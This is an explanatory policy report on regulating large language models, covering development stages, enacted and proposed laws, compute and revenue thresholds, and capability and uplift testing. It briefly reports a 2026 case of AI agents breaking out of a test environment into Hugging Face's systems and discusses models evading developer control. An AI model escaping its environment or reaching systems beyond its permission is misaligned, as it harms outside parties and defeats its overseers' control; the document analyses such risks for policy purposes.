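# Regulating large language models: which rules are needed, and what restrictions should apply to models judged dangerous

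## What a law on language models can regulate, and at which stage

The regulation of large language models consists of the laws and government policies that apply to AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and to the companies that build them. Nearly all of it dates from after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. California passed a law on the most capable models in September 2025, New York and Illinois followed, and the US Congress has yet to pass one. All these laws respond to the worry that a few companies are building models that might help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, or might do damage without being asked to. Governments have to decide what to require of those companies and when to keep a model from the public.

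Political opinion on regulating AI has shifted more than once. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI openly argued for licensing in 2023. Under licensing, a company would need a regulator's approval before going ahead with a powerful model. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. The Trump administration then took office opposed to state regulation of AI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of flaws in major operating systems on its own, and the White House began to study government review of models before release. The order it issued in June kept such review voluntary.

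### From training data to a released model

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. The same method now produces computer code and commands that operate other software. The predictions come from a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between units is a number called a *weight*. Training adjusts these weights, so no programmer writes the rules for the predictions. Anyone with a copy of the trained weights and enough computer chips can run the model.

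*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys the science, with advice from more than 30 countries and international organisations. It divides a model's life into six stages, which overlap in practice. First, the *developer*, the organisation that trains the model, gathers an immense number of examples from across the internet, removes duplicates and can also remove dangerous material. In pre-training, the model then processes billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Several laws use the total amount of computing used in training to determine which models they cover.

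The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet a polished assistant. The developer then adapts it in post-training. This may include further training on chosen examples, or reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Human raters judge some of the outputs, and a program can often check answers in mathematics and coding. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Some tests measure usefulness, while dangerous-capability evaluations measure whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm.

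The developer next builds the model into a product. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other software. A system may include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. It may also include tools and memory that turn the model into an *agent*, which pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. The difference between model and system matters to regulators because the same weights can be fairly harmless in a chat window but much more dangerous with access to a computer. The filter is also separate from the weights, so a person who copies the weights gets the model without the filter.

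A developer can then use the model inside the company before any customer sees it, or without ever selling it, which is called *internal use*. *Release* means making the model available to people outside the company. Most companies release a model through an app or a programming interface and keep the weights on machines they control. Others release an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download.

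Legal texts often use the word "deploy", but its definition varies. Bengio and colleagues use it for both internal and external use. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines it more narrowly. Under the statute, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to a third party, and doing so mainly for development or evaluation does not count. A developer could therefore use its own model to write software for a year without deploying it under SB 53. The statute covers internal use in separate provisions. Outsiders know least about this stage, because few people outside the company use or understand a model that is only used internally.

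The last stage, monitoring and updating, has no fixed end. Developers collect feedback, repair faults and fine-tune the model again. Gains in ability come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model compute for longer when someone uses it, so a model may be more capable in September than when it was tested in March. SB 53 addresses this by requiring a new report for any "substantially modified version" of a model. Other developers can also use a released model to build their own. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", without needing access to the teacher's weights. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 such examples.

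### Who acts, and who bears the duties

Several parties besides the developer are involved. A cloud host may own the chips used to train and run the model. A business customer builds its own service, such as a customer-service chatbot, on the developer's model, and may fine-tune the model first. The user types the request.

A law could put duties on any of these parties. SB 1047 would have covered developers, auditors and the operators of large computing clusters, and would have required the operators to check who their customers were. The laws that were enacted are more modest. CSIS found that California and New York bind only developers. Illinois adds rules for outside evaluators, and the EU gives companies that fine-tune another firm's model only light transparency duties. EU law uses the term "provider" for the company that puts a model on the market, while American texts use "developer".

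It makes sense to concentrate on the developer, because it holds the weights, sees the test results and can change course at every stage up to release, while a cloud host sees mainly how much computing a customer buys. The case for this focus weakens once the weights are public, because anyone can then alter and run the model and the developer cannot recall it. A law can also cover developers before release. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" (frontier models are roughly the most capable of their time) when it starts to train a large enough model, so it can have that status well before it has anything to sell.

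### The dangers at issue

Regulation of the models themselves addresses three kinds of danger. One is misuse, in which a person uses a model to carry out a cyberattack or develop a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

A model may also act in a way that nobody intended or can stop. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This happened during testing, so a rule that applied only at release could have come too late. The incident was still some way short of what researchers call "loss of control", where there is no clear path to regaining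 control. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, judged that systems of that time were not capable of it. That judgement is a year old, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, count unauthorised access to outside databases among the risks that have since gone from hypothetical to documented.

The remaining danger lies in how the developer handles the model, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring. Almost every framework that CSIS compared therefore calls for protecting the weights. The exception was a proposal from Anthropic, and CSIS found the omission surprising.

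California's definition of "catastrophic risk" shows what happens when a legislature turns such worries into statute. The risk must be a foreseeable and material one that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of these forms:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
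- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, the definition seems to miss cyberattacks in which a criminal closely supervises the model, because its clause on cyberattacks covers only conduct without human oversight. The definition deliberately excludes information that people could get in much the same form from a source other than such a model.

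Language models contribute to many other harms. Employers can use them to discriminate, fraudsters use them to write letters, and authors object to the use of their books in training. Other laws, such as civil rights statutes, criminal law and copyright, mostly govern these matters. Some states have added to them. Colorado has an act on algorithmic discrimination, as the law firm Alston & Bird notes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Utah, which requires chatbots in a variety of settings to identify themselves as artificial. That report, which Newsom commissioned around the time of his veto, left out the effects of AI on jobs and of data centres on the environment. The division between law on models and other law is less clear in Europe. The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy,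 and the EU's code of practice for such models treats large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights as risks to manage. The subject here is severe harm, and other harms are included only where a law on models covers them.

### General duties and restrictions on a particular model

Arguments about "regulating AI" often conflate two questions. One is which duties every developer of a powerful model should have, whether or not anyone has found fault with the model. The other is what a government may do to a particular model it judges to be a threat.

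General duties, such as writing a safety plan, assessing risks, guarding the weights and reporting accidents, can be fairly uniform and need only a rule for deciding whom they bind. Restricting a model requires evidence about that model, a standard of danger to judge it against, and someone with the authority to decide. An unnecessary ban also does more harm than an unnecessary report, because it takes a useful product away from everyone who relies on it, whereas the report only wastes some staff time. A ban that comes too late may achieve nothing, particularly if the weights are already public.

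Governments have either set general duties for developers or restricted models judged dangerous, but not both. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments by the day of release, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from internal use. These duties apply even to models that nobody considers dangerous. CSIS found that the newer state bills contain nothing like the shutdown obligation in SB 1047. The federal government had no statute on general duties, but on 12 June 2026 it used export controls to block non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

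*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each set up an evaluation regime and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would do this through licensing, which nearly merges evaluation with restriction because a regulator would have to judge every advanced model before release. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The Commerce Secretary would gain emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months. In New York, a proposed second RAISE Act would let the attorney general ask a court to restrict a model's release in the state.

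A government that wants to restrict a model needs evidence, and the developer holds most of it. Singer and colleagues present SB 53 as a way to obtain that evidence, with companies designing and disclosing their own safety practices and public bodies checking the claims. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank generally wary of regulation, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Checking those disclosures is the weak point. Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that outside researchers who looked into the Hugging Face incident had only a few days and limited access to company information. Checks that limited would give a government weak grounds for either banning or clearing a model.

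### Where the law stands in December 2026

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's amended RAISE Act and the Illinois law both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the amended RAISE Act as closely tracking SB 53.

The federal government still relies on promises. In September, six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, treats it as a continuation of self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the pledges remain voluntary and that the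 auditors have no deadline for finishing. The pledges may be less voluntary in practice than in law, since Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

The EU's rules for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services date from August 2023 and cover services offered to the public in mainland China, but not in-house research and development.

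| Jurisdiction | Binding rules on models? | Stage at which they act |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Yes, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models | When a provider puts a model on the market, and afterwards |
| US states | Yes: California now, New York and Illinois from 1 January 2027 | Internal use, release, and after incidents |
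| US federal government | No general rules; three bills pending | None by general statute; export controls hit two named models in June 2026 |
| China | Yes, for services open to the public | Before public release, and afterwards |

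## Which models the rules cover: thresholds of computing power, revenue and capability

A law needs a way to decide, before any testing, whether a developer must test a model. A model that meets the law's condition is a *covered model*, whether or not anyone has found it dangerous. Most of the laws start from *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs). Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the standard reasons for this choice. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can restrict access to the chips, and a statute can specify an amount of compute. The developer also knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, because it has to book the chips.

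### Estimating training compute

For a language model, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute, N is the number of active parameters (the weights used to process each piece of text), and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, processed in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active weight for each token. Passing the token through the network takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more.

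Training a hypothetical model with 200 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 4.8 × 10^25, operations. That is nearly five times the EU's threshold of 10^25, so the model would fall under the EU's heavier duties. It would not count as a frontier model in California, because its training compute is less than half the 10^26 threshold in the state's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, also uses 10^26.

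The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Suppose the invented model had 2 × 10^12 weights in total and used a tenth of them for each token. Someone who put the total into the formula would get 4.8 × 10^26 and wrongly place the model above all these thresholds. The formula also leaves out most of the computation used in reinforcement learning, which goes into generating large numbers of answers for grading. A developer has to add that separately.

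If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $140 million. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million. The rental price is an assumption, and a fixed number of operations becomes cheaper as chips improve.

These are the main lines that use training compute:

| Law or bill | Threshold | Status |
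|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25: the law presumes systemic risk | In force |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26; heavier duties if the developer's annual revenue also exceeds $500 million | In force |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Closely follows California | From 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26, set by decree | In force since January 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Before Congress |
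| US Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26, for reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |

Regulators mostly have to rely on the compute figures that developers report. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain all lacked an independent technical means of checking those figures or confirming that a developer had disclosed every relevant training run.

### The EU's presumption, and how a developer can rebut it

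In the EU AI Act, compute is only evidence for something else. The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, and a model belongs to that class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. So the underlying test is a model's position relative to the best ones, and the Act presumes that a model passes it once its training compute exceeds 10^25. (A much lower figure, 10^23, appears in the European Commission's guidelines as a sign that a model is general-purpose in the first place.)

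A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it can argue that its model, exceptionally, does not pose systemic risk despite the compute used. It might show that a large training run produced a model much less capable than the leading ones. The provider bears the burden of proof, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk. A provider whose model the Commission has designated as posing systemic risk can ask for a reassessment after six months.

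The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and the number of users. The Act presumes a high impact on the market once a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so reach alone can count heavily. Of the powers in these laws, this one is the best suited to dealing with a small but dangerous model. But officials still have to learn that the model exists and gather evidence about it, which is hard before release.

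The Commission may amend the threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Ansari calls the threshold static at a time when the compute used for leading systems has doubled about every six months. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. That advice made sense if the best models kept needing more compute, but Anthropic's recent figures make raising the threshold look risky.

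### Revenue, cost, spending and capability

SB 53 sets thresholds for both computing power and revenue. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties. The revenue threshold rose while the bill was in the legislature, and a California Assembly committee's analysis lists the increase among the changes that narrowed the bill in response to its opponents.

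Regulators can check a company's accounts more easily than its training logs, and a revenue threshold exempts universities and young companies from the heavier duties. But it would also exempt a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors and has not yet sold anything, at the stage when outsiders know least about its models.

Some bills have set thresholds based on the cost of training. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. It would also have covered a new version of such a model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, used the same $100 million threshold, and would also have covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million.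 A cost threshold exempts cheap projects, but as prices fall, it also exempts new models as capable as those it once covered.

Spending on research and development (R&D) covers the whole company's work, not just one training run. California's SB 27, introduced on 8 December 2026, would apply to a developer that has spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI R&D over the past 12 months, counting both computing and pay, and has trained at least one model using more than 10^25 floating-point operations. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors, give these figures in *Analyzing SB 27*.

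A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, shows how many proxies a drafter can reach for. Its list includes:

- a company valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of the business;
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development;
- more than $500 million a year in AI R&D;
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI-enabled products;
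- training with more than 10^26 operations;
- more than 500 employees working on AI.

The measure also sets a requirement for what the company's systems can do. This is needed because an ordinary software company with AI features could exceed the revenue threshold without training a powerful model.

A rule could cover any model with a dangerous capability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon. This seems more direct than a threshold of computing power or revenue, but it requires either an inexpensive first screen or a duty on a wider group of developers to test their models. Otherwise, someone has to run a dangerous-capability evaluation to find out whether the law requires one, and a developer that would rather not know can decline to run it.

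California may drop thresholds for the most basic duties. In *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), Newsom's office announced recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies. These would cover the models that thresholds miss, but the state would have to write a standard that suits both Anthropic and a five-person startup.

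### Anthropic's disclosure and the line of 10^26

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published by Anthropic on 4 December 2026, disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, the most common threshold. Some of those models advanced the frontier. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), quotes the article as saying "In many cases they used considerably less" and reports Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes post-training, so the low number does not result from leaving out reinforcement learning.

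Anthropic did not list which models were above 10^26 and which were below. Another commenter in that thread pointed out that "most" could still be true if Mythos and Fable, the company's strongest models, had used more than 10^26.

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, but many of its duties concern only particular models. Training one model above the law's computing threshold is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer, and its revenue is far above $500 million, so one such run would bring the company under the law. The report due at release, however, is required only for *frontier models*. A Claude model that took 6 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier model under the statute, however capable it is. Anthropic could sell it in California without publishing that report, though it might well publish one anyway. A rival that kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations would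 not be a frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

The way SB 53 counts later modifications softens this a little. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer then applies. Suppose the developer of the invented model uses 3 × 10^25 operations for post-training, raising the total from 4.8 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^25. A later update of the same size raises it to 1.08 × 10^26, which is above the law's threshold of 10^26, so the model becomes a frontier model.

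However, if the developer instead trains a successor from scratch, with better methods and 6 × 10^25 operations, the count restarts at zero and the stronger model stays outside the law. An outside company that fine-tunes another developer's frontier model is also free of these duties, since SB 53 requires the developer itself to have used, or to intend to use, the full 10^26 operations. The Commission's guidelines for the EU set a lower threshold for outside companies. A company that modifies another firm's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is 1.6 × 10^25 operations for the invented model.

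The disclosure is less of a problem for the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because a model can use considerably fewer than 10^26 and still be well above that threshold.

The figures also weaken part of the case against a lower American threshold. A draft bill that Anthropic wrote, which was circulating in Congress by October 2026, would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post that 24/7 Wall St. reproduced in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he argued on 30 November that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the bill would cover much weaker systems. Four days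 later, Kaplan's article showed that the gap between the proposed threshold and most of the year's Claude models was less than tenfold.

Sacks's other point, about cost, still holds, because compliance has fixed costs that a large company can absorb more easily than a small one. At the rough prices above, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million, which a well-funded startup could afford. The burden on that startup depends on what the law requires. A short report is a small burden for a company that can pay for such a run, but a full outside audit may not be.

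### How capability gets around the count

Anthropic's models fell below the threshold because its methods improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and used it to estimate that training was becoming about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about 15 months. The estimate is uncertain and the rate may not hold, but even half that rate would make any fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

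Developers can also get capability in ways that training compute does not measure well. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists four techniques that Pistillo and Villalobos identified for producing a frontier-level model below a threshold:

- fine-tuning a smaller model that already exists;
- reusing components of existing models;
- expanding a trained model into a larger one, which inherits what the smaller one learned;
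- spending much more computing when someone uses the model.

A good rule for counting compute solves part of this problem. When one company does all the work, SB 53's running total should cover the fine-tuning and probably the expansion, because both build on an earlier model whose training already counts. Reuse across companies is harder to cover, since the second company may not know how much compute the first one used.

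None of the training thresholds in Ansari's survey count the computing done when a model is used. A model can do better by attempting a problem a hundred times and keeping the best answer, or by reasoning for much longer before it replies. In Ansari's example, a capability might need 10^26 training operations if the model answered in one pass, but only 10^24 if it could make repeated attempts. The extra computing costs money with each use, however, so the technique may put a capability within reach of a determined group without making it cheap for everyone.

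Distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's output, shows how little a stricter count of computing power can achieve. The preamble to the EU AI Act includes the generation of synthetic training data in the total. Suppose the invented model is the teacher and writes 10^10 tokens of worked solutions. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so this takes 4 × 10^21 operations, one twelve-thousandth of what the teacher's own training took. Suppose the student has 2 × 10^10 active parameters and has already been trained on 10^13 tokens, which took 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Adding the synthetic data hardly changes that figure. The student can acquire some of the teacher's most valuable skills and remain at about an eighth of the EU's threshold. The first version of New York's RAISE Act addressed this more directly by covering models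 derived from a frontier model on that ground alone.

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set limits for themselves based partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, but not reinforcement learning. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article that show how much this can matter. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparisons are rough, because the two companies measure loss on different data and Anthropic tested the models under different settings, but they are enough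 to show that loss is a poor trigger on its own. Kaplan adds that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own.

### Covering companies instead of models

If no property of a single training run is reliable, a law could instead cover the company developing the model. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They proposed basing coverage on a characteristic of the company, such as spending $1 billion a year on AI R&D. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to the list of advisers in the Carnegie report by Singer and colleagues.

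They argue that training compute was already becoming less closely tied to capability. They also argue that danger comes from a company's conduct across all its models, including unfinished ones. Whether a thief can copy the weights depends on the company's security, and whether an internal agent escapes control depends on how staff use and supervise it. A rule for companies would also leave small developers alone, and a company could not avoid it by splitting its work into several smaller training runs.

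Anthropic's individual runs may be small, but Josh You of the research group Epoch AI, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts its spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. That is a rate of nearly $40 billion a year. At the prices assumed earlier, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than one per cent of that. Much of the money presumably goes on serving customers, but about a fortieth of it would be enough to reach a $1 billion threshold for R&D. A rule based on spending would therefore have covered Anthropic throughout 2026, and regulators would not have needed to work out which Claude models were above 10^26 operations.

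One objection to financial thresholds is that a small firm can also build a dangerous model. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings for SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that new legislation may then be needed. Distillation and falling costs make this risk more likely. A company with 30 employees and a fine-tuned copy of someone else's model could fall below every financial threshold and have weaker safeguards than any large developer.

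Defenders of the company-based approach can answer that the largest developers usually reach a dangerous capability first, so a law that covers them gives the government early warning and time to prepare before smaller firms catch up. This is a good argument for starting with the big companies, but a less convincing one for covering only them, because smaller firms would still have no duties under the law once they caught up. How much time the government gets depends on how quickly others can copy the leaders, especially through open-weight models.

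Spending tests can also catch the wrong companies. A carmaker might spend $1 billion a year on self-driving software without training the kind of model these laws are meant to cover. SB 27 addresses this by counting only spending on frontier AI and also requiring one model above 10^25 operations. SB 53 also combines the two approaches, but its compute threshold is ten times as high, and a company that never reaches it is exempt regardless of size. SB 27's combination looks sounder after Kaplan's disclosure.

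### What thresholds can be used for

Every trigger makes mistakes in both directions.

| Trigger | Wrongly includes | Wrongly misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Large models that turned out mediocre or are now outdated | Efficient and distilled models, and those that gain ability from computing at the time of use |
| Cost of training | Wasteful runs | The same capability once prices have fallen |
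| Company revenue | Firms with large sales from other products | Well-funded laboratories with few sales |
| R&D spending | Big spenders on harmless research | Small firms that copy or adapt strong models |
| Capability test | Models that do well on a test but add little danger | Untested models, and abilities the test does not measure |
| Position relative to the best models | The leaders, even if none of them is dangerous | Dangerous models some way behind the leaders |
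| Designation by a regulator | Models that officials misjudge | Models that officials do not know about |

Defenders of compute thresholds usually concede most of the criticism. Ansari concludes in *Beyond Training* that thresholds remain useful for initial screening but are not enough for a whole regime. Pistillo and colleagues, who are more sympathetic to thresholds, also want capability evaluations and monitoring after release. On this view, crossing a threshold means only that a model should be examined more closely. Kaplan's disclosure does not refute this view. He himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and almost no other measure is available before a model exists.

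A first filter still has to catch the most advanced models, and a threshold of 10^26 operations no longer does so reliably. If the first duties are light, giving the developer of a harmless model some paperwork is better than missing a dangerous model, which nobody outside the company would then have to examine. That favours a low threshold, nearer to 10^25, with expensive duties such as audits kept for companies that also spend or earn a great deal. Sacks's worry about small firms would then apply mainly to the light duties. Even this threshold would miss a distilled model of 1.2 × 10^24 operations, so a regulator also needs something like the Commission's power to designate models below it.

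The threshold will also need frequent revision, at least once a year if efficiency is really improving sixfold a year. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but only the legislature can change them. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027.

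## What tests can show about how dangerous a model is

A regulator who knows only that a model is above a threshold knows almost nothing about how dangerous it is. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means to do harm, a motive to try it and an opportunity to succeed despite the safeguards. When a criminal misuses a model, the motive is the criminal's, so the tests need to cover only what the model can do and what its safeguards fail to block.

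### Question sets

The cheapest test is a list of questions with known answers. Specialists write the questions, the model answers them, and the score is the share it gets right. Anyone can run the same list on every new model, so scores are easy to compare.

A high score shows that a model has knowledge, but a beginner may be unable to use that knowledge. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, point out that leading models already beat experts on benchmarks of laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, but that those benchmarks don't test the manual skill laboratory work requires. Question sets can therefore provide better evidence that a model is not dangerous than that it is. If a model does badly on easy questions after testers have tried hard to get good answers from it, it would probably be little help to someone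 building a weapon.

The best models now score so near the top of some tests that the tests are *saturated*, meaning they cannot show how much further the models' abilities go. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated Anthropic's tests of whether it could do research on its own. Anthropic concluded that it could not, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) wrote that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated an important field of research.

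METR has the same difficulty with its own tests. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities. It needed other evidence as well to judge that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

Harder tests would help, but they may soon become too easy as well. In a benchmark called MirrorCode, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code, and they can already complete versions that would take a person weeks. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also lists as evidence open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's own infrastructure, and public information about what models achieve outside tests. The report includes "noteworthy absences of evidence" as well, which are reassuring only if somebody would have noticed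 and reported the missing event had it happened.

### Trials with and without the model

A regulator mostly wants to know a model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. A randomised trial comes closest to measuring this. Researchers recruit people without training, give a random half access to language models and the other half only the internet, and compare how many in each group complete a task. The difference is called *uplift*.

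Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions from June to August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the product was a harmless virus. They received training in safety and in using language models, but not in biology, and had to work out which materials they needed. One group could use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

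The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Success rate | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Core tasks, as assumed in planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks, as experts and skilled forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Core tasks, observed | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Growing cells only, observed | 68.8% | 55.3% |

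Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the comparison is weak. The data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. If the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A rough calculation suggests that, at success rates this low, researchers would need about 440 people in each group to raise that chance to 90%.

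Other measures point to a modest benefit. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models reached that step. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main measure. In the transcripts, the models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong DNA sequences, which a novice could not easily spot. This may explain why the benefit was small. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

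This is decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 could not turn many novices into competent virologists in one summer, but poor evidence about the models of December 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since written that the company has "seen concerning results in bio uplift trials" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), though the remark includes no figures. The laboratory conditions also differed from those of a real attempt. The researchers supplied equipment and materials that a criminal would have to obtain, but a criminal might have more time or some training.

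Trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, six months after their last session, and by then developers had released newer models. Tests at a computer are easier to organise. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people from fields such as English and philosophy on biology questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience on longer coding and agent tasks. Such studies leave out the manual work, where many of the Boston participants failed. It would be sensible to repeat the laboratory trial regularly, with more people and a count of completed steps, and to use the results to calibrate the faster tests that a developer can run before each release.

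### Simulated cyberattacks

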